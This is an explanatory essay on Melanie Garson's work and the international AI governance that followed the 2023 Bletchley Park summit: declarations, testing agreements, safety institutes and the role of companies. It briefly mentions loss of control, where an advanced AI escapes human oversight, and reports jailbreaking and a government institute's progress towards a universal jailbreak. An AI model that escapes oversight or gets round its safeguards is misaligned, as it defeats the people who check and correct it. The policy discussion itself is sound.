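# Melanie Garson on international AI governance and the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

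## Melanie Garson's work and the Bletchley Park summit

Melanie Garson is an associate professor in international security at University College London (UCL). She studies tech geopolitics, or how technology and the companies that control it shift power among states. This includes the international governance of AI, governments' efforts to agree on how to manage a technology that a few companies build and that crosses borders easily. The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Garson then worked at both UCL and the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), the policy organisation that the former British prime minister founded.

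### From mediation to tech geopolitics

Garson came to technology through the study of conflict. She has a first degree in Oriental Studies from Cambridge, a master's in law and diplomacy from the Fletcher School in Massachusetts, where she specialised in negotiation, and a doctorate from UCL. The Jio Institute's *Dr. Melanie Garson*, the fullest of her public biographies, also lists early jobs with the Centre for Jewish Arab Economic Development in Israel and the United Nations Association in New York. Before UCL she was a solicitor in the disputes department at the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, with some experience of public international law and arbitration. She is also an accredited mediator.

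She has taught at UCL since 2010. Her best-known course, "From Cyberwarfare to Robots: The Future of Conflict in the Digital Age", dates from 2016, according to Cybertech's *Dr. Melanie Garson*. She also teaches international negotiation and tech diplomacy, which covers how governments negotiate over technology with each other and with companies. She trains Treasury officials in problem-solving.

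Her biographies agree that she spent four years at TBI, where she set up the work on cyber policy, but they give no start or end date. CTech's July 2022 interview with her, *The internet is “at risk of fracturing” amid geopolitical unrest*, gave her title as policy lead for Europe, Israel and the Middle East in TBI's Internet Policy Unit. By November 2022 she was cyber policy lead and the unit's acting director. A 2024 conference biography, MIT Technology Review's *Melanie Garson*, still lists her at TBI, while MWC Barcelona's *Melanie Garson*, online by January 2025, describes the job as a past one. She therefore probably joined in 2020 or early 2021 and left in 2024 or at the very start of 2025.

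Garson was a senior member of TBI's staff when she made her public remarks around the time of Bletchley, and she sometimes spoke explicitly for the organisation. "As an institute, we are very much tech optimists," she told CTech. Since 2025 she has spoken as an academic and adviser who no longer works there. An unsigned TBI paper, however, is no evidence of what Garson herself thinks.

Garson co-wrote the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change's *Disrupters and Defenders* (2022), a study of what technology companies did in the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. She discussed it in *Global Tech Companies and the War in Ukraine* (2022), an episode of her UCL department's podcast, UCL Uncovering Politics. She said that Google switched off mapping data in Ukraine so that an attacker could not use it to find people in hiding. Microsoft, she said, defended Ukrainian government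 systems against a cyberattack on the day of the invasion and moved government data to cloud servers abroad. She said that nobody coordinated these steps, but that together they had tipped the balance of power.

Garson worried about how the companies reached their decisions. They were making policy "on the fly", under extreme pressure, and some of their chief executives explained the interventions as a moral obligation. Garson did not object to the sentiment, but she argued that if each company picks its conflicts by its own conscience, nobody can predict what it will do in the next one, and that this destabilises the wider system. She gave the mass departure of technology companies from Russia as a case where good intentions might have backfired, because governments cannot tighten sanctions gradually if the companies all leave at once, and Russia may turn to Chinese suppliers. The interviewer,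 Emily McTernan, asked why states should support these unelected companies when they could regulate them. Garson accepted the need for rules on competition and online safety, but thought that governments should also work in partnership with companies that can act faster than any state. The interview took place a year before the Bletchley summit and was about the internet and war, not AI.

Since leaving TBI, she has kept her UCL post and taken on others. She directs research and insights at ISTARI, a cyber security group, and the Council on Geostrategy lists her as its Ada Lovelace Adjunct Fellow in Technology Geopolitics. She also contributed to the "review and challenge" stage of the UK's recent defence review.

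### The summit and its guests

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, convened the summit, and about 150 people took part. According to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials wanted a small group of countries, academics, companies and civil society representatives who had already done some thinking about the subject, with a wider debate before and after the summit.

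The UK government's official list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), contains 27 foreign governments, some 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 entries under academia and civil society, and seven multilateral organisations. Neither TBI nor UCL is on it. Because the list gives only organisations, it cannot establish whether Garson attended, but no known source places her there. TBI did have a part in the preparations. At a Chatham House event before the summit, Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, thanked TBI, Microsoft and Chatham House for holding discussions on AI governance in the run-up.

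The list included China and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. Sunak's decision to invite Beijing caused a dispute in his own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that the Chinese government sees AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak argued that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China joined the declaration on the first day, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a roundtable on unpredictable leaps in AI capability, but China did not take part in the second day's agreement on testing.

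### Why only frontier AI

The summit dealt with frontier AI, officially defined as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the ...". The definition names no technology and sets no fixed threshold, so the models it covers change as AI advances. Participants at Bletchley had in mind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and its equivalents.

In the web version of its *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the UK government justified the narrow agenda by arguing that a small set of potential harms is most likely to arise at the frontier or, in a few cases, from very specialised systems. These harms were misuse, for instance in biology or cyberattacks, and loss of control, where an advanced system escapes human oversight. The Declaration also covered the specialised systems, under the phrase "relevant specific narrow AI".

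Weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, critics called on the government to widen its scope beyond frontier AI, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. The disagreement continued at the summit, as the UK government's notes from the first day's roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), show. The group on loss of control, led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current models posed no existential risk but that the evidence could not rule one out for future models. Another group, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, used the word "existential" for the threat that AI already posed to democracy, human rights and equality. Participants never settled which risks should come first. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) takes the position that work on one kind of risk does not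 exclude work on the other.

### What governments agreed

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to on 1 November, is the document with the widest support. New Zealand was on the list of confirmed attendees but not among the countries in the Declaration, which it joined in October 2024. In the text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants agree that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They also agree that many of the risks are international and so call for cooperation, and that the companies developing the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe.

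The countries then set an agenda to build a common scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response, working with one another "as appropriate".

The Declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, so it is not legally binding. Its verbs are diplomatic ("affirm", "encourage", "resolve"), and it sets no deadlines or penalties and creates no body to check on progress. The countries also wrote that their approaches might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which leaves each of them free to regulate strictly, lightly or not at all. The British government later reported that the Declaration had "committed" countries to collaborate, but that commitment was only political.

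All the countries present also agreed to support a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, under the working title "State of the Science". The UK commissioned the report and chose its chair, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, who worked with an advisory panel of experts from the participating countries. No government has to accept the report's findings, and the interim version, Bengio (2024), carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government that supported it. The full report followed in January 2025 and was the work of 96 experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). The report was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments.

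A much smaller group reached the agreement on testing on 2 November, when ten countries and the EU met leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The British chair summarised their conclusions in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants agreed that the riskiest capabilities of new models need testing before and after release, and that developers should not do all of it themselves. Governments said they planned to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards shared methods, and pass results to other countries where they safely could. They would cooperate with governments "with aligned interests and relevant capabilities", which helps to explain why the list of participants was short.

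A week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the technology department reported that the summit had produced a joint agreement for frontier models to undergo safety tests before and after their release. That summary is fair, but the agreement's wording is softer. Governments planned to act "depending on their circumstances", and companies agreed to support "appropriate" independent evaluation of their next models. The participants did not specify which tests a model must take or what counts as failing, and they gave no government the power to stop a release. The testing agreement was a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise by a company or a state that no law or treaty enforces.

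### What the UK and others announced

Britain set up the UK AI Safety Institute by its own decision, not through the summit, and presented it as a national contribution to the testing agreement. It was the first AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the existing Frontier AI Taskforce would become a permanent institute with the same chair, Ian Hogarth. Its first job was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024.

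The institute would have priority access to a £300 million network of publicly funded supercomputers. It needed this because evaluating large models takes compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. The launch announcement included no legal power to demand a model from a developer, so the institute depended on companies' promises to let it test their systems before release.

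The UK announced partnerships with the American AI Safety Institute, which was also new, and with Singapore. Other governments responded with varying enthusiasm. Canada and Japan looked forward to working with the UK institute, while Germany said that it noted the institute with interest and would explore the possibilities.

Several other items are often listed with the summit's results but were not agreements between its participants. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their safety policies on 27 October, before the summit opened, with the British government's encouragement. The UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa.

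Participants suggested more demanding measures but did not adopt them. Several thought that the existing voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course". Some proposed that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown otherwise, and require it to pass a series of "gates" before release. Another proposal was for governments to begin testing models during training, and participants in the roundtable on loss of control raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development. Participants agreed to return to the more ambitious policies at the next summits, which South Korea and France had offered to host.

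## What the summits achieved and left unresolved

No public statement by Garson on the Bletchley summit or the later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi has been found. She may well have made one, since her biography as an adviser on tech diplomacy lists commentary for the BBC, Sky, CNN, Fox News, France 24 and Deutsche Welle, and live interviews often leave no searchable text. Her opinion of the summits is therefore unknown, and the assessments below are other people's.

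### The closest Garson came

Garson was the guest on the Foundation for Science and Technology's podcast on 16 February 2024, three and a half months after the Bletchley summit. The published summary lists cyber politics, digital conflict, equal access, AI and the physical infrastructure behind digital technology as topics. It does not mention any summit, and the foundation published no transcript with it.

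Garson also contributed to a TBI report on AI policy published on 13 June 2023, before the summit. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) called for a national laboratory named Sentinel to research and test safe AI, with the aim that it become the "brain" for both a British and an international regulator. It also suggested that Britain and its allies, including the United States, might press the UN to adopt urgent safeguards under a new framework. The listed authors are Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth. Garson is one of seven contributors, so she evidently had some involvement in TBI's thinking on international AI governance before Bletchley, but the credits do not show which passages she worked on or which proposals she favoured.

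### Early verdicts on Bletchley

Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute published *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful* (2023) five weeks before the summit opened. He described the summit's aims as building a shared global understanding of the risks from powerful foundation models (the general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT) and taking first steps towards a global approach. His article was a forecast, written before the Declaration was agreed, but the two aims he named are a reasonable standard for judging what followed.

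Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was much kinder, writing in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit had "moved the world forward on AI safety". He thought that some of the scorn reflected the British state's damaged reputation, and that a similar event under Tony Blair in 1998 would have met with fanfare. He based his case on a comparison with the early internet, which spread without any such conversation about its dangers. If that delay made the internet's problems harder to fix, an early discussion of AI is worth having even when it settles little.

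The comparison suggests that talking early gives governments a chance to act early but doesn't guarantee that they will. Martin seems to have accepted this, because in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024) he called Bletchley an important start to an ongoing process.

In the same article, Brent Mittelstadt, also of the Oxford Internet Institute, said that by concentrating on frontier AI, the summit was "effectively" ignoring what researchers already knew about the harms of existing AI systems and the ways they had developed to address them. He argued that governments had no need to wait for more evidence before regulating, and asked why there was "such a reluctance to take any steps towards hard regulation". The British chair's position was that work on one kind of risk does not exclude work on another. This answers Mittelstadt's complaint about the agenda but not the one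 about regulation, since the participants adopted no binding rules for frontier AI either.

Martin valued the conversation itself, while Mittelstadt wanted laws. A summit could also succeed by bringing rival powers together, getting them to agree on the risks, or giving countries without frontier developers a say. The later summits did better on some of these measures than on others.

### Rivals in one room

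Bletchley's clearest diplomatic success was getting the United States and China to sign the same text. In the *Time* article *AI Safety Summit Puts U.S.-China Relations in the Spotlight*, Henshall (2023) considered China's involvement significant but noted that questions remained about its cooperation with the United States.

The next two summits took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024 and in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India co-hosting the Paris summit. DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that China signed the final statement in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not. The consultancy took this as a sign that efforts to cooperate on regulation were fragmenting. It described a summit with more competition than coordination, where President Emmanuel Macron promoted France as an AI power and the American vice-president, JD Vance, sharply criticised European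 regulation.

Fifteen months earlier, British politicians had argued about whether China should take part at all. Now Britain, which had founded the summit series, refused to sign its main document. Britain and the United States refused for different reasons. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security, while Vance objected to excessive regulation. A stronger text might have won over Britain, but it would probably have pushed the United States further away.

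All the main powers still came to Paris, so the summit succeeded in attendance. However, the refusals to sign show that attendance does not guarantee agreement. They also undermined the second aim McBride had described, a global approach, because the country with the leading AI companies stayed outside the agreement.

### From "safety" to "action"

The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, while the one in Paris was called the AI Action Summit. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained in *France's AI Action Summit* that "action" meant the adoption of AI, and that the new name marked a move away from focusing only on safety. According to DGA Group, the Paris summit left safety to side events.

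Peter O'Brien, a correspondent for France 24, reported on the first day of the summit that some people he had spoken to there felt that concerns about safety and risk had been sidelined. He said Macron's announcement of €109 billion in investment had taken up the whole day. But in a television interview the evening before, Macron had called for global regulation and, when asked whether AI threatened democracy, had hesitated and then said yes. O'Brien saw this as typical of a president who likes to hold two positions at once.

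Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told the same programme that the shift went well beyond France. Even many people who had warned of existential risk were now calling for innovation, she said. She attributed this partly to the commercial opportunity and to pressure from powerful companies on governments to side with them. Another reason, she said, was that people who work on AI's effects on society also want to see it improve lives.

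Governments changed their priorities for economic and political reasons, not because of new evidence that frontier AI is safe. That scientific question stayed open, and work continued on the International AI Safety Report, the study that began at Bletchley. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Stephen Clare, one of its lead authors, said that more than 30 countries and intergovernmental bodies backed it, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), a summary of the session. Clare said that many risks that had been theoretical were now being observed, and mentioned deepfakes and cyberattacks that use AI. But he also said that users now found it much harder to "jailbreak" models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards.

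The report is the best evidence for Martin's view, and it weakens McBride's forecast. Governments gained a common account of the risks that outlasted the change of mood at the Paris summit. They did not agree on how much weight to give those risks against growth and national advantage, which a scientific report cannot settle.

### Rules that bind

None of the four summits produced a treaty or any other binding rule. The most specific commitments came at Seoul, where sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. These promises were more precise than anything agreed at Bletchley, but they were voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds.

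Chowdhury's main complaint on France 24 applies to this arrangement. AI companies, she said, write their own tests, grade them and publish the results. The tests that attract attention mostly measure performance on medical and legal exams, physics and coding, and the public learns little from them about discrimination or security. She wanted independent auditors and a legal "safe harbor" to stop companies from suing outsiders who investigate their systems. Ethical hackers who look for flaws in software already have such protection. Extending it to people who investigate AI systems would require national law, which a summit cannot make.

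Jeremy Kahn, who covers AI for *Fortune*, made a similar point about where rules come from. He expected little from the US federal government and more from the states, because a law in one large state can change how a company behaves nationwide. California's governor had vetoed one AI safety bill, and Kahn predicted another attempt. The state passed a law on frontier models later that year. The European Union's AI Act is also a binding law passed by a legislature.

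By February 2026 some experts had given up on universal agreement. At another New Delhi session, summarized in Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026), Bella Wilkinson argued that the geopolitical climate ruled out a worldwide consensus on governing AI, but that coalitions could still agree on particular priorities. Mathias Cormann, secretary-general of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was more hopeful about shared standards. According to Digital Watch's summary of his session, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, he pointed out that 50 countries had adopted the OECD's 2019 AI principles. He named coordinated transparency and incident reporting as the most important safety measures to build now.

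The two positions are fairly compatible. Countries that cannot agree on when to stop a dangerous model might still agree to tell each other when a model has caused harm. Such an agreement would be far less than the international regulator Blair and Hague imagined in 2023.

### Countries without frontier developers

Five weeks after Bletchley, the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) published *State of Compute Access* (2023), a study of who has the computing power that AI requires. The research group Omdia assessed 55 countries for the study on 25 indicators, from chips and data centres to power supplies and skills. AI training depends on parallel computing, which splits a task between many processors, but in 47 per cent of the countries the big American cloud companies offered no local access to it. The United States, China and Germany had 60 per cent of the machines on a list of the world's 500 fastest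 supercomputers, and East Africa had no supercomputers.

The institute concluded from this that countries without the infrastructure have no "seat at the table" and cannot shape the rules, because debates about governing technology focus on what the leading countries produce. Compute was one of Garson's subjects at TBI, but the paper does not name her.

Taken literally, the claim does not fit Bletchley. Kenya and Rwanda joined the Declaration, and the study puts Rwanda among the countries in the very early stages of building up compute. But neither took part in the second day's agreement on testing. TBI was right in the sense that the group discussing what to do with the models was much smaller than the group discussing the risks.

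The New Delhi summit gave these countries more attention. The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* said the summit aimed to move beyond "abstract debates about potential and risk" and show how AI could improve lives. The institute argued that low- and middle-income countries could lead in adopting AI because they have fewer old systems to replace and populations comfortable with digital technology.

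Speakers at the summit were less sure that adoption would be easy. According to Digital Watch, Rajesh Nambiar, head of the Indian technology industry association Nasscom, warned that the gap between countries with and without AI would far exceed the earlier digital divide. He blamed scarce, expensive computing power and poor-quality data. Wilkinson suggested that countries with few resources could pool their compute. TBI had also recommended this in 2023, using the EU's shared supercomputers as the model.

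But a country can run its hospitals and schools on foreign models and still have no say in how developers test them or when they release them. Macron made a similar complaint in Paris, saying that a small group, mostly private interests, controlled tools on which billions of people rely. In New Delhi, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, who had led a roundtable at Bletchley, said smaller states should invest in rigorous testing and learn to turn scientific findings into policies that work, according to Digital Watch. Testing gives a government its own evidence about a model it did not build. But it takes experts and compute, and Singapore has far more of both than most of the countries that had little role in the frontier summits.

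## Safety institutes, technology companies and international coordination

Garson has argued since 2022 that governments cannot manage an international technology crisis without the companies that own the technology. She made the argument about the internet and war, and has not applied it to frontier AI in any known text. But frontier AI also comes from a few companies that most governments do not control, so it is a fair test of her reasoning.

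### Why she wants companies at the table

She set out the argument in *Disrupters and Defenders*, which she wrote with her TBI colleague Pete Furlong, and in a later article and several podcast interviews. She was still working on the subject in April 2025, when she appeared on the investment firm Seedcamp's podcast. The topics listed in Seedcamp's summary include technology companies as geopolitical actors, but the conversation was mostly about defence and the summary does not include her reasoning.

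Garson starts with who owns the internet. In the 2022 paper for the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, she and Furlong showed how Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had each expanded into several layers of the internet, from undersea cables and data centres to the apps people use. Smaller companies can matter as much. Fastly, which stores copies of websites on servers close to their users, had about 5 per cent of its market in June 2021, when a fault in its network disrupted Amazon, Reddit and British government websites.

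Because technology companies own the infrastructure, they can intervene in a conflict, often before a government has decided what to do. Later research supports this point. Schroeder (2025), in *Building the digital front line*, found that these companies gave Ukraine essential and often irreplaceable help, largely without being asked in the early months.

Garson returned to her worry about unpredictable companies in ITSPmagazine's *Hurricanes, Hacktivists, & HPCs*, a podcast recorded in spring 2024. She said that international stability depends on having a rough idea of how others will react, and that companies, unlike states, answer to shareholders. She mentioned Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud system, which Google and Amazon run, and asked whether a cloud company should control how a government at war uses its data or stay neutral. She left the question open, but wanted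 companies to have a code of conduct or a place in the international discussions where such questions come up.

She and Furlong had made more detailed recommendations in 2022. They said each company should publish a policy on how it will act in geopolitical crises, with advice from experts on conflict and international law, and set up a crisis board to apply the policy. They also said companies should open offices near the places where governments negotiate, as Microsoft did opposite the UN in 2020. The equivalent for governments is tech diplomacy, which Denmark started in 2017 and more than two dozen countries have taken up. Garson told UCL Uncovering Politics that many foreign ministries still understood technology too poorly to notice when an obscure negotiation over internet standards mattered.

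Garson's step from the companies' power to partnership with them is the part of her argument most open to dispute. A company's power explains why governments have to deal with it, but they could do so by giving it orders. Others have started from similar facts and put more weight on control. Csernatoni (2025), in *Corporate Geopolitics*, wanted governments to insist on transparency and accountability from the technology giants. Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025), in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, warned that governments' growing reliance on defence firms was eroding their sovereignty. Garson also wants transparency and accepts that some regulation is necessary, but in a crisis she relies mainly on policies that the companies write for themselves.

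### The Starlink example

Her clearest example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. After the invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Musk for help, and Musk responded within two days. Ukraine eventually received 5,000 terminals. SpaceX donated 3,667 of them and the American aid agency USAID sponsored the other 1,333.

The Ukrainian army came to depend on the service, and later in 2022 Musk threatened to stop paying for it. In *Harnessing the Power of Tech Companies for the Hyperconnected Battlefield*, Furlong and Garson (2023) judged that Ukraine could not put a viable alternative in place within a year. Their second example was the drone maker DJI, which condemned the Russian and Ukrainian armies' use of its products and halted sales in both countries. They concluded that a country's sovereignty could come to depend "on the whim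 of an individual CEO". The same passage had appeared two months earlier in the Tony Blair Institute's *Software and Hard War* (2022), which has no named author.

The example supports Garson's warning more than her remedy. Musk and the Ukrainian government were already talking, often publicly on Twitter, but Ukraine lacked a firm commitment, which the US Defense Department later partly provided by signing a contract with SpaceX. A government that knows what it needs may get more from a contract than from inviting a company to a summit. But it can only sign contracts for needs it has foreseen, and Garson's proposals mostly concern unforeseen crises.

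### Who commands the companies?

In Ukraine, the American companies and the American government mostly wanted the same outcome, so the war was a poor test of which would prevail in a dispute. The events of June 2026 were a better test. A presidential order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced ones. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

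This is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies have become independent powers. Garson never claimed they had, but in her Starlink argument she treats the chief executive as the decision-maker, and in June the decision belonged to the Commerce Department.

However, only one government had the authority to order the withdrawal or reverse it. A country that runs its public services on American models therefore depends on the decisions of both the company and the US government, and it may be unable to predict either. Garson's point about stability applies to states as well as companies, because it is hard to plan around a government that announces a voluntary framework and uses compulsory powers in the same month.

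British commentators had begun to worry about this by the summer. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) observed that middle powers were realising that their access to American technology might be less stable or more conditional than they had hoped. Holly (2026), in *Britain needs domestic AI power now or risks becoming a US vassal*, imagined the United States rationing other countries' use of its models, a speculative scenario that the events of June make harder to dismiss.

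*AI isolationism “would be a mistake”* (2026), which the Tony Blair Institute published after Garson had left, argues that sovereignty in AI means being able to make strategic choices, and that most countries should not aim for self-sufficiency.

### Companies as signatories

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security suggests a larger role for companies. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026 alongside ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

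Companies had signed international declarations before. An earlier Paris Call, on trust and security in cyberspace, had the support of 81 governments and more than 700 companies when Garson and Furlong wrote about it in 2022. They also pointed to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which had grown from 34 companies in 2018 to about 150. They saw both as signs that companies were helping to shape international norms. The AI agreement is much smaller, so it is weak evidence that companies have only now become parties to diplomacy.

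It also does little for predictability, which was Garson's reason for involving companies. Shared alerts would help governments react to an incident. But "where appropriate" leaves open when outside testing should happen, and a government could not tell from the text what OpenAI would do with a particular model.

Another weakness is that agreements between companies and foreign governments depend on the consent of the companies' home state. In the June case, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, all American companies, signed a text that their own government did not. If Washington objected to one of them giving foreign testers access to a model, the company might have to break its promise.

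### Who writes the rules?

Garson and Furlong also wanted technology companies to set up a joint "self-regulatory" board, with members from every layer of the internet. The proposal did not give governments a seat. The board would coordinate the companies' policies in a crisis and keep them in line with international law. Garson told UCL Uncovering Politics that such a forum could also help companies divide up the work, so that they did not waste resources duplicating it.

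AI companies made a comparable offer at the 2026 G7 meeting, where their leaders sat beside the heads of government and proposed a common framework for setting standards, under which companies and governments would share some of the oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society helped write the standards and the standards were enforceable. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed an independent regulatory organisation for frontier AI that would define benchmarks and set standards under government oversight.

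By 2026, a leading AI company was proposing a more direct role for government than Garson and Furlong had in 2022. The comparison is a little unfair, since their board was meant for wars and internet shutdowns, where speed matters more than it does in testing a model before release. There is usually time for someone else to check a frontier model. Rumman Chowdhury's complaint that AI companies write and grade their own tests would apply to a purely self-regulatory board, however well the companies coordinated.

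### A "NATO for the internet"

Garson's most ambitious proposal is an alliance of states, which she and Furlong called the Digital Infrastructure and Defence Alliance. In her podcast interview, she described it as a kind of "NATO for the internet". It would grow out of the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a political statement that the United States and some 60 partners supported in 2022. Its members would guarantee each other's internet infrastructure, align their regulations, invest together in countries with poor access, and deal with technology companies through a single point of contact.

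The guarantee works roughly like Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. A country whose networks run on Chinese equipment may feel unable to vote against China in technical standards bodies, even where their interests differ, because it cannot risk losing its supplier. If the alliance promised to keep it connected, the country could vote as it liked. Garson disliked the usual division of countries into "like-minded" and the rest, and wanted membership open to states that did not fit neatly into either camp.

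States could not honour this guarantee alone, because private companies own much of the infrastructure. Garson made this point, and it is probably her best argument for bringing companies into an international agreement.

TBI later extended the idea to compute. In techUK's *International Collaboration to Prevent the Next Digital Divide* (2022), which has no named author, the institute proposed that the alliance offer trade and security guarantees covering everything from semiconductors to internet access. The proposal looks harder to carry out after June 2026, because the United States would be the member most able both to relieve a shortage and to cause one.

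### Compute and the power grid

Garson discussed unequal access to compute in the 2024 interview with ITSPmagazine. She complained that the discussion was all about generative AI and advanced tools, while people took the ageing infrastructure underneath for granted. She called this the "what lies beneath" problem. She said Senegal had bought a supercomputer to be on the list of countries that owned one, and that it was sitting unplugged in a basement because the country had nothing to connect it to. She also said that supercomputers do not give a country access to cloud services if its power grid is unreliable.

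She blamed Western governments for part of this. They had been "enthusiastic, but fickle" investors in poorer countries, while China and Russia had taken a long-term approach. The Chinese company Huawei had become a dependable partner for many African states. She thought countries tended to vote with their infrastructure provider at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets telecommunications standards.

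Garson proposed what she called "compute diplomacy", in which countries would agree to build data centres where clean power is plentiful, such as Norway, and share the capacity. The Tony Blair Institute had used the phrase more broadly in *State of Compute Access*, where it called for Britain to share its knowledge of how to build and use compute, and to help other governments recruit experts and test AI models. The institute also proposed a public, private and philanthropic fund to subsidise access to AI servers. Garson told her interviewers that "we" had recently produced the index behind the paper, so she evidently regarded it as partly her team's work.

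This is in tension with the Starlink argument. TBI found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 65 per cent of the world's cloud market, and that Meta had bought 30 times as many of the leading AI chips in 2023 as the British government had procured for its national research facility. It concluded that the countries with the strongest relationships with large technology providers would be best placed to build up their compute. That may well be true, but a government that gets its compute this way becomes dependent in the same way that Garson warned about in Ukraine. Reliance on Amazon can also influence a country's vote if reliance on Huawei can.

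### Where the safety institutes fit

Garson has made no known public statement about AI safety institutes, but they matter to her argument because they are the main way governments have tried to learn about frontier models without relying entirely on what developers tell them.

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit to link their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. They wanted to develop common methods so that one country's test results would be meaningful in another, and tried out a joint test on Meta's Llama 3.1. The institutes did not need Meta's permission because anyone can download that model, but they need the developer's cooperation to test most of the leading American models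 before release.

The two largest institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British one became the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime, cyberattacks and weapons. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department made it the industry's main point of contact for testing and told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. This is awkward for a network that exists to build common methods, because one of its most important members has been told to resist other members' rules. Technical cooperation can survive this, since two governments can agree on how to measure a model's skill at hacking and still disagree about whether to restrict the model.

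The British institute has kept its reputation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described it as the anchor of Britain's leading role in international discussions on AI governance. The institute also tested Anthropic's Fable model and, as Holly reported, made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak". This knowledge is useful to a government, but Britain still depends on the developer to fix the problem, or on the American government to insist on a fix.

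TBI has proposed giving the UK institute a basis in law without turning it into a regulator, though there is no sign that Garson signed the proposal. A statute would make it harder for a minister to change the institute's purpose by announcement. But unless the statute also included a right of access to models, the institute would still test only what companies let it test.

The United Nations has the widest membership and faces the same difficulty. According to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which produced an assessment in 2026. In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute wanted such a panel to map access to compute as well, with a global register of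 the most advanced chips. Governments could vote for this register, but they would need chipmakers and cloud companies to fill it by disclosing what they had sold and where they had installed it.
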